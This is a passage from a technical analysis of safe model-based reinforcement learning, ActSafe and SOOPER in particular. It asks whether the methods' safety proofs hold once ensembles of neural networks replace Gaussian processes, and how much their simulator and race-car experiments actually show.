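Before it has any data, a Gaussian process has wide error bars, set by the kernel and the norm bound. How much untrained networks disagree depends only on the scale of their random starting weights, which is unrelated to the cart. As and colleagues call it impractical to ensure safety with such networks unless the agent has other prior knowledge, so they use an unpenalised warm-up of 200,000 steps. The theorem assumes a policy that is already safe, but the warm-up gives the agent only data and a policy that its own model predicts is safe.

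In another experiment, the agent first trains for 300,000 steps in a simulator and then moves to an environment with different motor gearing and floor damping. If the second environment were a real machine, the early violations would happen only in the simulator. Networks that learned from one simulator can all agree on its gear ratio, however, so their disagreement may not reveal that the real motor is stronger. But As and colleagues found the uncertainty penalty crucial for staying safe after the move.

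SOOPER needs no such warm-up. As the theorem assumes, it starts with a prior policy that should be safe under every model in the initial plausible set. Wendl and colleagues train this policy either in simulators with randomised dynamics, with a penalty where the simulators disagree, or on recorded data, such as 2 million transitions from a navigation task. This step of the proof carries over only if we assume that the simulators or recordings are good enough to make the prior policy safe.

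### When the state itself is learned

The calibration event concerns one fixed function f, which gives the cart's next state for each position, speed and push. In the deep version of ActSafe, the agent sees only camera images. A recurrent state-space model, a type of network developed by Hafner and co-workers, compresses these images into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how the numbers will change.

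The network learns the compression together with the dynamics. The first number in the compressed state might be three times the cart's position after one episode, and a mixture of position and speed after retraining. When the compression changes, so does the function f that the agent is trying to learn, so there is no single f that belongs to all the sets Q_1, Q_2, …, as the proof requires.

Wendl and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their image-based task. They train an encoder in advance on stacks of three 64 × 64 greyscale images, then learn the dynamics of its output. If the encoder stays fixed, its outputs represent the same things from one episode to the next. There may still be no true f, because the encoder can discard something that affects the next state. Suppose the encoder ignores the few slightly brighter pixels that show a slick strip of rail. The same latent state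 and push can then lead to two different outcomes, depending on whether the rail is slick, and no function with independent Gaussian noise describes that dependence.

The latent state also has no natural scale. If retraining doubles all its values, the networks' disagreement doubles too, even though the agent's uncertainty has not changed. The penalty weight λ from the proof would compensate, because its formula divides by the noise level, which also doubles, but a λ fixed by tuning would not.

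*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) puts a set of plausible transitions around the learned latent dynamics and uses held-out trajectories to adjust the set's size so that it captures the transitions the system actually makes. This target is more modest, since a statement about observed transitions does not require a true f. The calibration and test trajectories must still be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. A new policy or a retrained encoder would break this condition.

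### What disagreement leaves out

Even when the state is known, ActSafe's plausible model set is now a list of M networks. The calibration event occurs only if the true dynamics equal one of these networks at every state and action, which practically never happens. Vignola and colleagues proved that a long enough list of Gaussian process samples contains one close to the true dynamics, but As and colleagues have no such result for trained networks.

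More generously, we can treat the networks' disagreement as σ_n and check whether some multiple of it covers the error. SOOPER uses its ensemble this way. Suppose five networks predict that a braking push will stop the cart at 83, 84, 85, 86 and 87 cm. The mean is 85 cm and σ_n is 1.4 cm. On the slick strip the cart stops at 93 cm, so the error is 5.7 times σ_n. All five networks learned from the same 1,000 transitions and smoothed over the only 20 that came from the strip, so adding more networks would only estimate the same wrong mean more precisely.

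Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide epistemic uncertainty into five parts:

- approximation error, because no network of the chosen type can represent the truth
- estimation bias, because training pulls all networks in the same direction, for example towards smoother functions
- data uncertainty, because a different dataset would have produced different networks
- procedural uncertainty, from random starting weights and the order of the data
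- distributional uncertainty, because conditions change between training and use.

Training networks that differ only in their starting weights and data order reveals only the procedural part of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues trained such an ensemble on a function that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right. On the left, the networks all failed to fit the oscillations but made similar predictions, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low. Their error was counted as noise, although there was almost none in that region. ActSafe and SOOPER would not penalize an error of this kind, because their penalty depends only on disagreement between the networks.

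*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) raises doubts about the procedural part too. It studies simplified networks in which only the last layer learns and which have more parameters than data points. It proves that the variance between such networks' predictions equals the expected squared difference between the predictions of one network and an infinitely wide one. The variance therefore measures how much the prediction would change with a larger network, and in general it is not the variance of a Gaussian process. Making every network wider would reduce it without any new data. Real networks also train their earlier layers, so the result is only a guide to how they behave.

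*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that ensembles capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from random training, and that this appears to be the largest part. That would explain why disagreement between ensemble members is often useful for deciding where to collect data. But a safety proof needs error bars that cover the whole error. Any uncovered part is more dangerous when an agent searches for high reward, because the agent can find and exploit its model's blind spots, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns.

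### Measurements on dynamics models

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test, on a published ensemble of five predictors for a four-legged walking robot. The predictors' disagreement is used as a penalty on reward, much as ActSafe uses disagreement as a penalty on cost. Disagreement was very good at ranking errors, and its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90 over predictions up to 100 steps ahead.

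The ensemble's disagreement was too small even one step ahead. The average error was 8.3 times the average disagreement, compared with 0.8 times for a calibrated Gaussian. Error bars of one standard deviation covered 16% of outcomes instead of 68%, and they would have had to be 6.6 times as wide to reach 68%. At 100 steps, they covered 4.6% and would have had to be 31 times as wide.

Part of the long-range shortfall arises because the published code feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors at every step, so their differences cannot build up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. The one-step shortfall matters more for ActSafe and SOOPER, because their proofs add up one-step uncertainties along a path and use λ to account for the later consequences.

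Each of the five predictors also shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Singh trained new ensembles to measure the effect of sharing. On two held-out episodes, the root-mean-square error one step ahead was about 2.8 times what the ensemble's disagreement implied when the networks shared parameters, and 1.6 times when the five networks were separate. Separate training therefore narrows the gap a lot but does not close it. The comparison rests on only four independent trajectories, and the separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total.

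There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Singh compares predictions with recorded next states, which may include noise that error bars around f need not cover. The data used to train the published ensemble is unknown. The study also covers only one robot with one gait on flat ground, which probably makes the results look better than they would during safe exploration, where each new policy is meant to visit unfamiliar states.

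*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) tested ensembles on five simulated systems with three levels of measurement noise. It compared the stated and actual coverage of nine prediction intervals, from 10% to 90%, over many steps. Following sampled trajectories, as ActSafe does, was the best way to pass uncertainty from step to step. This method's average calibration error of 0.075 corresponds to a typical gap of about 9 percentage points between stated and actual coverage. The gap was about 27 points for a method that replaces the ensemble's predictions with a single Gaussian at every step. Adding networks widened the intervals only up to a certain ensemble size, so an ensemble that was still overconfident at that size stayed overconfident.

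Shahid and Fleming's alternative predicts a single network's errors from its past errors in similar situations, and reduced the typical gap to about 7 points. When they used it in place of the ensemble in a well-known planning algorithm, the reward on a simulated running task rose from 7,100 to 7,170, and the reward on three other tasks was nearly the same. High reward is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. The test systems started from the same range of states as the training data, so this study doesn't measure coverage under a new policy either.

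### Recalibration and conformal prediction

According to Singh, Malik and co-workers applied the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues in 2019 to correct the error bars of trained dynamics models in reinforcement learning. Wendl, As and their colleagues describe deep versions that use the ensemble's raw disagreement instead. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* notes that neural networks' one-step predictions can be recalibrated, but that this gives calibration only on average.

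Conformal prediction gives a precise guarantee without assuming anything about the network. Suppose the cart has completed n calibration episodes. For each one, the agent computes the largest ratio of error to disagreement at any step,

S_i = max over t of |s_{t+1} − μ(s_t, a_t)| / σ(s_t, a_t).

It sorts these scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the multiplier for its error bars. With 99 episodes and α = 0.05, this is the 95th score. If a new episode is exchangeable with the old ones, the widened bars cover all of its steps with probability at least 95%.

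The guarantee no longer holds when the next episode uses a new policy, because calibration episodes from the safe seed are not reliable evidence about a policy that heads for the slick strip. To restore the guarantee, the agent would have to collect calibration episodes with the new policy before it knew whether that policy was safe. Covering a hundred episodes at once with 95% probability would also require α = 0.0005 for each episode, and therefore at least 1,999 calibration episodes per policy.

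*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal prediction around a single learned model and collects new trajectories with the latest policy in each training round. This keeps the model's data current, but on a real machine those trajectories would already have to be safe. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method with high-probability safety guarantees throughout learning. Standard adaptive conformal prediction, like the running score of Zhang and colleagues, limits only the long-run share of misses, so safety at every step requires further assumptions.

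Singh also tried the simplest repair, a separate multiplier for each prediction length. The multipliers restored the published ensemble's coverage at one standard deviation when fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, coverage was 84% instead of 95%, because large errors, which a safety proof depends on, were more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

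On episodes not used to train the networks, the multipliers produced 67% coverage on average at 100 steps, almost exactly the target. But only 72 of 180 individual checks were calibrated, so average coverage alone is not enough to judge calibration.

### The worst case becomes a tuned setting

ActSafe's deep version simulates one path, choosing a network at random at every step, and adds λ·‖σ_n‖ to the cost. If the plausible set were a list of five networks, the agent could instead easily find the worst case by simulating a policy under each network and taking the highest cost.

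Choosing a new network at every step can hide a danger. Suppose one of the five networks predicts that the brakes barely work. A cart that follows this network at every step leaves the track, but one that follows it at only a fifth of the steps may still stop in time. The penalty has to compensate for this, but As and colleagues tune its weight λ, so the proof no longer guarantees that it does.

A larger λ can correct error bars that are too narrow by the same factor everywhere, but not by a factor that varies from place to place. It also does nothing where all the networks agree on a wrong prediction. Tuning λ is awkward for safety because the obvious way to find out that it is too small is to watch the agent exceed its budget. That is acceptable in a simulator. Wendl and colleagues varied λ in SOOPER on a simulated pole swing-up task and found that a larger value made the agent meet its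 constraint more consistently with little loss of reward, so λ did not need precise tuning on that task.

The deep version of SOOPER also has to learn the cost function. Wendl and colleagues extend the proof to this case by adding an error bar to the predicted cost. They assume that the cost function has a bounded norm under a known kernel, which with the usual kernels means it must be continuous. The cost in their navigation tasks jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone, so the extension does not cover these tasks.

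ActSafe's Gaussian process experiments use the proof's model, but even they replace its worst case with random trajectories, which deviate much less. Suppose the model's prediction of the cart's movement has a standard deviation of 1 mm at each step, and β_n is 3. Under the worst plausible model, the error can be 3 mm in the same direction at every step, which puts the cart 30 cm off course after 100 steps. The random trajectories leave out β_n and draw a new error at each step, so their errors mostly cancel. Among ten such trajectories, the largest deviation to the right is only about 1.5 cm on average.

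### Keeping the policy within the budget

In the theorem, ActSafe chooses the best policy from its safe set. In the deep version, it has to train a policy network with 750,000 parameters by many small steps, and each step could take the policy over the budget. As and colleagues use a log-barrier method by Usmanova and co-workers. In simplified form, it maximises

J(θ) + η·ln(d − P(θ)),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, J is the objective, P is the pessimistic cost and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as P approaches the budget d, which pushes the policy back. It is undefined above d, so the method has to start from a policy within the budget.

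With small enough steps and unbiased estimates of J, P and their gradients, the method can guarantee that every intermediate policy stays within the budget, but As and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally satisfy the condition on the estimates. Suppose the budget is 25 and the true pessimistic cost is 24, but the agent estimates it at 21. The estimated margin is then 4 instead of 1, so the barrier pushes back only a quarter as hard. The next step could raise the true cost to 27, which exceeds the budget, while the estimate rises only to 24.

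As and colleagues still found that the method kept costs within the budget better than an augmented Lagrangian, a common alternative that does not guarantee feasible intermediate policies. Unbiased estimates would keep P within the budget, but the full proof would not hold because P depends on the ensemble and the tuned λ.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. If the sum reaches d, the prior policy takes over. The agent trains its own policy in simulated episodes that end whenever this switch would occur, so it can use ordinary reinforcement learning methods instead of a constrained solver. The proof requires the pessimistic estimate to be an upper bound, but in the deep version the estimate comes from another neural network. If that network underestimates the remaining cost, the agent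 can switch to the prior policy too late.

### Theory as a guide to design

As and colleagues do not claim that their theorem certifies the deep version. They write that the idealised algorithm is difficult to implement but shows that a practical one should explore where the model is uncertain, judge safety pessimistically, and choose only policies that pass that test. Their conclusion describes applying these ideas heuristically to large problems. Wendl and colleagues go further and present their hardware tests as evidence that the theory carries over to the real world.

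The case for using the theory as a guide is strongest for exploration. To find informative data, an agent only needs to identify where its model is worse, and Singh's results suggest that ensemble disagreement can rank errors well. The guarantee that exploration ends in time does not hold for ensembles, because it relies on Gaussian process uncertainty, which never grows with new data and shrinks at a known rate, while disagreement between retrained networks can grow.

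The case for ensembles is weaker for safety, because the cost bound depends on the size of the errors. Penalizing disagreement among the ensemble's members still makes an agent more cautious in unfamiliar states, which is a good reason to do it. But with an ensemble, the theorem does not guarantee a stated probability of staying within the budget.

| Step of the proof | Theory | Deep version | Status |
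|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | A policy known to be safe | ActSafe: 200,000 steps without a safety penalty. SOOPER: a prior policy from simulators or recordings | Missing during ActSafe's warm-up; still an assumption in SOOPER |
| Target of learning | One fixed function f of a known state | With images, the dynamics of a learned latent state | Fails if the encoder changes; unproved if it stays fixed |
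| Confidence set | Contains f everywhere and always with probability at least 1−δ | A list of networks, or their disagreement | Unproved; too narrow in Singh's tests |
| Worst case | The highest cost in the set, or a penalty with a proved λ | A penalty on disagreement with a tuned λ | Upper bound no longer guaranteed |
| Known cost | Given in advance, or learned with a norm bound | SOOPER: learned by a network | Proof does not cover costs that jump |
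| Choice of policy | Only policies or actions that pass the pessimistic test | ActSafe: log-barrier steps. SOOPER: a switch based on a learned cost estimate | Rule kept, but estimation errors can break it |
| Expansion | Uncertainty shrinks at a known rate | Disagreement as a reward for exploring | Idea kept; no bound on the number of episodes |

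## What the experiments measured

The proofs do not cover the versions of ActSafe and SOOPER used in practice, so only experiments can show whether those versions stay within the safety budget. Researchers have tested both in simulators, and SOOPER also on a real race car.

### Gaussian processes on two small systems

The tests closest to the theory used Gaussian process models of a pendulum and a cart-pole. As and colleagues set the pendulum a speed limit of 6 and allowed no excess. For the cart-pole, they measured how far the cart strayed beyond 0.5 from the centre of its rail and allowed a total of 0.75 per episode. In both tests, the agent explored for ten episodes without pursuing reward, then used its model to plan a task it had not practised, swinging the pole upright.

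ActSafe incurred no safety cost on either system while it explored. Two comparison agents did: ActSafe without pessimism, which planned with the mean model alone, and OPAX, which seeks uncertainty without a safety constraint. Pessimism, the allowance for model error, therefore mattered for safety here. ActSafe earned less reward than the other two in the final task.

Costs are never negative, so a total of zero means that no step of any exploration episode broke a limit. This is a stronger result than an average cost within budget. The cart-pole agent therefore used none of its budget of 0.75, which fits with its lower reward.

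### Safety Gym from camera images

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without running into hazards. On all three tasks, As and colleagues trained the neural-network version of ActSafe from camera images, with a budget of 25. Each run lasted 5 million steps, divided into episodes of 1,000 steps. After every training epoch, they ran 50 episodes to estimate the current policy's expected reward and cost. They repeated the main comparison over ten training runs, each with a different random seed.

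They compared ActSafe with three other methods, all of which had the same unpenalised warm-up:

- LAMBDA, an earlier method by As and co-workers that also learns a model but enforces the budget with an augmented Lagrangian
- BSRP-Lag, a model-based method by Huang and co-workers
- Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a widely used method that learns no model.

ActSafe exceeded the budget by much less than the others on all three tasks. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than ActSafe but exceeded the budget by much more. BSRP-Lag generally earned less reward and was less safe than either, although it used a newer type of world model than ActSafe.

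The text gives no numbers for these costs. On the plots for the goal and button tasks, the cost scale is labelled up to 75, three times the budget, but some of that range may cover costs from the warm-up, when no agent had to be safe. As and colleagues describe the result as a drastic reduction in violations, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee of no violations in any episode.

Results were similar for Doggo, a four-legged robot that is harder to control. ActSafe stayed within budget and earned moderately less reward than LAMBDA. There are no results for Doggo's box task because all the baselines failed to learn it.

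### Does exploring for its own sake help?

An agent that only seeks reward can get stuck inside its safe set. To test this, As and colleagues removed most of the rewards for partial progress from three Safety Gym tasks. In the button task, for example, the robot normally earns reward as it makes progress, but in the new version it earned nothing until it was within 0.1 of the button. ActSafe did far better on all three tasks than a greedy version that collected data only by pursuing reward. ActSafe exceeded the safety budget once, in the goal task.

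On a cart-pole task with rare rewards and a budget of 100, only ActSafe and an agent with an uncertainty bonus found useful policies, and ActSafe's policy was better. A greedy agent and one that explored with random actions both failed.

More surprisingly, ActSafe had learned enough to solve the same task after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX, which could go anywhere, needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe had a smaller region to explore and so reached the rewarding states sooner. This advantage depends on the rewarding states being inside the region that the agent can certify as safe. If they were beyond a stretch that is hard to certify, the constraint would slow the agent down.

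### Removing the barrier or the pessimism

Yarden As and colleagues also removed parts of ActSafe to see which ones kept it safe. The log barrier kept costs lower than LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian did, but with slightly less reward.

One experiment moved agents from a simulator to shifted dynamics on two variants of the goal task, with five seeds. The transfer was not always safe without the barrier and the uncertainty penalty. The penalty sometimes reduced the reward.

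Finally, a simulated humanoid had to walk through a field of poles. Each pole it hit counted as 1 toward the safety constraint, as did falling. ActSafe violated the constraint much less often than OPAX and made similar progress. A ready-made controller handled the walking, so the humanoid only had to learn where to go.

### SOOPER on simulated tasks

SOOPER starts from a prior policy, so its experiments test whether an agent can improve on that policy without exceeding the budget. Wendl and colleagues trained each prior policy under one set of dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under another. They used five seeds per task and averaged costs over 128 episodes.

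The text gives no final rewards for the five main tasks, so the last column of the table shows the range of axis labels on the reward plots. This range is only a rough guide because all methods share the same scale.

| Task | What costs | What changes after the prior policy's training | Final reward relative to the prior policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | Collisions and hazard zones | Motor gearing | 2 to 4 |
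| RaceCar (simulated) | Hitting obstacles, leaving the arena | Forces between tyres and ground | 1.50 to 1.65 |
| CartpoleSwingup | Cart too far from the centre | Pole length, gearing | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| HumanoidWalk | Joint positions beyond limits | Friction, hip gearing | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| WalkerWalk | Joint speeds beyond limits | Torso length, gearing | 1.3 to 1.4 |

On the humanoid, the labels stop at 1.0, so online learning seems to have added little or nothing.

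The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also falls back on a backup policy, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, two standard solvers for constrained problems that do not guarantee safety during learning. Only SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within budget. The labels on the cost plots extend to 50 above the budget for PointGoal2, 100 for the cart-pole and 200 for the humanoid, which suggests that some methods exceeded the budget by a wide margin.

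Wendl and colleagues chose a demanding measure of safety, the highest estimated cost at any point in training. Random error in the estimates tends to push this maximum up. They also summed costs without discounting, although their theorem limits the discounted total. The undiscounted total within an episode is never lower than the discounted one, so this also made the test stricter than the theorem.

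Wendl and colleagues also trained a prior policy entirely on recorded data, and SOOPER improved on it while staying within budget. They report that SOOPER was the only method to satisfy the constraint throughout learning in the image-based cart-pole task.

Another experiment tested how much of SOOPER's learning speed comes from the prior policy. It reduced the radius of the goal in a navigation task from 0.3 to 0.15, which made the goal harder to find. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned quickly. A variant that used the same prior policy for safety but learned its own policy from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes. A hand-written backup that only braked was also safe, but learning was slower.

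### The real race car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over about 100 rounds of learning, judging by the scale of the plot, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within budget throughout. Wendl and colleagues ran five seeds, then repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car. They again ran five seeds and got the same outcome.

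The experiment with the real car is the most convincing, because nobody designed the car to fit the assumptions. For example, the car's motors and the motion-capture system both respond with a delay, so the car's next measured position depends on earlier commands as well as the latest one.

The car could still touch a tyre and stay within budget, because the cost of a collision is proportional to the car's kinetic energy and a gentle bump adds little to the total. The estimates are also likely to be less precise than in simulation, because Wendl and colleagues probably used fewer than 128 episodes per estimate on the real car. Using 128 would require 12,800 drives per seed over 100 rounds.

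### Noise that the theorem does not cover

SOOPER's proof assumes that Gaussian noise is added to the next state. Wendl and colleagues tested a different kind of noise by adding a uniform random disturbance to every action in the five simulated tasks. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and the highest of six noise settings changed them by up to 0.25 in either direction. SOOPER stayed within budget at every setting, even though the prior policies were trained without this noise.

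They conclude that safety holds for a very general class of noise as long as the prior policy satisfies the constraint. But even with a perfect model, a safe prior policy is not enough. Suppose the budget is 25, and in half of all episodes an early gust costs the cart 40 whatever the agent does. In the other half the prior policy costs nothing, so its expected cost is 20. After a lucky start, the cost so far plus the expected cost still to come is zero, so SOOPER may take risks that raise this sum to almost 25. Leaving out discounting, the expected cost can then approach

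(40 + 25)/2 = 32.5.

Gaussian gusts can divide episodes in nearly the same way, so this is a counterexample to the safety theorem as published. The case for SOOPER's safety therefore depends more on the experiments than it was meant to. On the tested tasks, the problem did not push the measured costs over budget, perhaps because the uncertainty penalty left enough slack. One repair would be to let the agent use only the margin of 5 that the prior policy had before the gust.

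In the sweep over λ on the cart-pole, this slack cost only a little reward.

### What an average over episodes hides

Averaging over many episodes is the right way to test a limit on expected cost. But an average hides individual disasters, and even over 50 or 128 episodes it is less precise than it looks when a few episodes account for most of the cost.

If 14% of a cart's episodes have a cost of 250 and the rest have none, its expected cost is 35, well over a budget of 25. An average over 50 episodes would still be within budget 28% of the time, and an average over 128 episodes 8% of the time. An unsafe policy could therefore easily go unnoticed if it lasted for only one training epoch, but it would almost certainly show up in later estimates if it persisted.

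Policies that meet the budget also often appear to exceed it. If exactly 10% of episodes have a cost of 250, the policy just meets the budget, but an average over 50 episodes exceeds it 38% of the time. ActSafe's single violation in the sparse goal task may therefore have been an estimation error.

Averaging over seeds can also hide budget violations. If four seeds have a cost of 10 and the fifth has a cost of 60, the mean is 20, which is within budget. The median is even less sensitive, because two of five seeds can exceed the budget by any amount without affecting it. In their main comparison, As and colleagues report means over ten seeds, but elsewhere they report the median over five by default.

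### How much five safe runs can show

The failure probability δ applies to a whole training run. Each seed produces one run, so five seeds give only five observations of whether a run is safe from beginning to end.

Let p be the probability that a run violates the constraint at some point. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

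(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five runs this gives 1 − 0.549, or about 45%, so five safe runs are compatible with an algorithm that fails in almost half of its runs. For ten runs it gives 1 − 0.741, or about 26%. These limits assume that every run was safe, which a plot of the mean or median does not show.

| Safe runs, no failures | Upper limit on the probability of a violation |
|---|---|
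| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To support a δ of 0.05 by experiment alone, researchers would need 59 runs without a failure. SOOPER's five main tasks, with five seeds each, give 25 runs, but pooling them only limits the average probability of failure across those tasks, and one task could be much more dangerous than the rest. Every method also starts from the same prior policy on a given task, so the runs provide little evidence about how often training a prior policy this way produces an unsafe one.

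A few seeds can be enough to show that one method is safer than another. If all five runs of one method had fewer violations than all five runs of another, chance alone would produce that ordering only one time in 252. The experiments are therefore good evidence that pessimism and a fallback policy reduce violations, but weak evidence for any particular probability of avoiding them.

### Error bars and replication

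None of these experiments measures how often the model's error bars contain the true dynamics f, although the proofs assume that they do. This would be easy to check in a simulator, because its code contains f. Researchers could compare f with the error bars at the states each new policy visits, before the agent learns from those states.

Low cost can't reliably replace such a check, because a cart whose error bars are far too narrow can still stay within budget if its model happens to overestimate the danger, or if it can earn its reward without going near the line. Wendl and colleagues write that their ensemble gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice, but as support they cite the performance of the agents that used it.

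No independent group seems to have replicated either set of results. Yarden As, Stelian Coros and Andreas Krause co-wrote both papers. The SOOPER experiments don't include ActSafe as a baseline, so they don't show which of the two is safer or learns faster. Both teams have published their code, so another group could run many more seeds and check the error bars.
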